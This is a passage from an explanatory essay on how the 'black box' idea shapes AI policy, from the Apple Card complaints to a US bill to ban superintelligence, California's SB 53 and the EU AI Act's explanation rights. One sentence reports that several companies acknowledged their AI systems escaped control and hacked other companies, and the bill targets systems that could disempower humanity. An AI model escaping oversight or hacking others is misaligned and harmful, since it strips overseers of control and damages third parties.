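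The entrepreneur was wrong about how far the bank could explain its decisions, but the complaints still led to improvements. Apple's website now describes the information the bank uses to set credit terms. In June 2020 the companies also started a program that gives some rejected applicants a list of steps toward approval. By the time of the report, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had been approved for a card.

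The phrase "black box" probably wasn't responsible for much of this. The regulator opened its investigation because of alleged sex discrimination, which is illegal, whereas using an algorithm that customers don't understand is not. The complaint may also have drawn more attention than most customers' complaints would because an Apple co-founder was involved.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

Goldman Sachs could explain its decisions when a regulator asked, but the companies that make general-purpose AI models admit that they can't fully explain their models' decisions. Politicians have begun to use this admission to argue for legislation. On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by his office, Sanders argues that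 AI company leaders, by their own admission, "do not fully understand the technology" and are losing control of it, so it would be irresponsible to let them make it more advanced.

The sponsors unveiled the legislation on September 23, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* by Sanders and Casar, lists its main provisions:

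- a permanent ban on AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity
- a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has set rules and a process for reviewing models
- up to 20 years in prison for people who violate the ban or the pause, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies

None of these provisions depends on whether developers understand their models. As summarized, the bill would ban a sufficiently capable system even if its makers could explain every answer it gave, and would permit a weak one that nobody could explain. This is partly for a practical reason, since a regulator can test what a model does more easily than how well its makers understand it. But ignorance alone would justify a ban only until researchers understood the systems better. Justifying a permanent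 ban also requires the claim that nobody could ever safely control them. Sanders makes both claims in the same sentence, although Slovic's research on risk suggests that a lack of control alarms people more than a lack of knowledge does.

Sanders did not rely on the first claim in an earlier bill. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which he introduced in March, would halt the construction of AI data centers until Congress passed laws on safety, jobs and the environment. The bill justifies this by listing statements and plans by prominent people in technology and business. Elon Musk compares AI to "summoning the demon," and Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that it will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. Others predict huge job losses.

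The March bill contains no finding that developers don't understand their models. It quotes a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but leaves out the letter's warning that not even the creators of powerful AI systems can "understand, predict, or reliably control" them. A possible reason for the change by September is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently acknowledged that their AI systems had escaped control and hacked other companies, incidents that may have made an admission of ignorance seem more relevant.

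Press coverage gave more weight to control than to understanding. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban, and said that companies admit they may not be able to control their models. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, who opposed the bill, accepted that advanced AI raises real questions but called a ban "a profound mistake" because better AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). This trade-off resembles the choice that researchers gave people between accurate and explainable systems, where many accepted opacity in return for a better diagnosis.

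### Companies that know too little or tell too little

Supporters of a California law started from nearly the opposite premise, that AI companies know things about their models that the public doesn't. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of a bill on the largest AI developers, quotes an expert group's view that these companies have the fullest information about their models' abilities and risks. The group compared them to tobacco companies, which concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. Disclosure is the obvious remedy, and the bill before the committee would make large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days.

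In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (2025), two New York legislators welcomed California Governor Gavin Newsom's signing of SB 53 in September 2025. In the wider California debate, San Francisco Public Press reported that experts warned against letting companies regulate technologies that "even they don't fully understand."

Both premises can be true, since a company may keep its test results secret and also not know why its model produced them. The California bill emphasized secrecy and required disclosure. The federal bill's sponsor emphasized ignorance and loss of control, and his bill would impose a ban. This fits Burrell's account, in which disclosure helps with secrecy but not with complexity. However, two bills by different politicians can't show that the premise determined the remedy. Sanders may have wanted a ban for other reasons and then chosen arguments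 to support it.

Uncertainty can also be an argument against a law. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and submit to outside audits. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but said rules had to rest on evidence about how AI systems were developing. According to the committee's analysis, rules based on limited evidence may not work, but by the time the evidence is stronger, it may be too late to prevent the harm. Someone who hears that nobody understands AI could therefore support either immediate rules or more research first.

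Politicians have also used the metaphor to criticize the government. In June 2026, the Trump administration suspended two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In August, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) warned that customers might turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" government process could suddenly cut off access to American ones. Here the phrase describes official decisions that outsiders can't follow or predict, and it supports an argument about how the government should oversee AI rather than how well anyone understands the technology.

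### Transparency and explanation in European law

The European Union's AI Act gives some of these demands legal force. Article 50 contains transparency duties, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act's dates and took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley. The general starting date in the table comes from SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), and the other dates come from Lewis Silkin (2026) and AKOS, a Slovenian regulator.

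| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, and disclosing deepfakes | August 2, 2026 |
| Putting machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems launched on or after August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026 |
| The same marks, for systems already on the market before then | December 2, 2026 |
| Most duties for high-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring and credit | December 2, 2027 |

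Article 50 of the EU AI Act helps people recognize AI, but not understand it. A company can tell users they are talking to a chatbot, and mark everything the chatbot produces, without knowing why it gives a particular answer. A politician who promised that these duties would open the black box would be overstating what the duties require.

Article 86 comes closer to what the Apple Card customers wanted. It applies when an organization bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision significantly affects someone. If that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organization for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

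The starting date of this right is less clear than the others. Article 86 appears to apply from the general date of August 2, 2026, because the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems but not the remedies for people affected by them. However, the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the amendment also postponed the rules for classifying them. People may therefore find the right hard to use before December 2027.

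An organization probably doesn't have to trace a model's internal calculations to satisfy Article 86. The factors that Goldman Sachs gave the New York regulator might come close to what the article requires. This makes the right workable for complex models, but an organization could list the main factors without showing that the model's weighting of them was fair, which the Hague judges wanted some way to check.

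The right is also of little use to people who don't know that a system has assessed them, such as those SyRI flagged. The Act separately requires that people be told when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them, but that requirement is among those postponed to December 2027.

The Act also does not cover all automated decisions. Its definition of AI is not meant to include software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Ofqual's formula might therefore fall outside the Act, even in a country where it applied, and so might SyRI if it really was a simple decision tree. Students and benefit claimants would then have to rely on other laws for an explanation, even if the system had seriously affected them.
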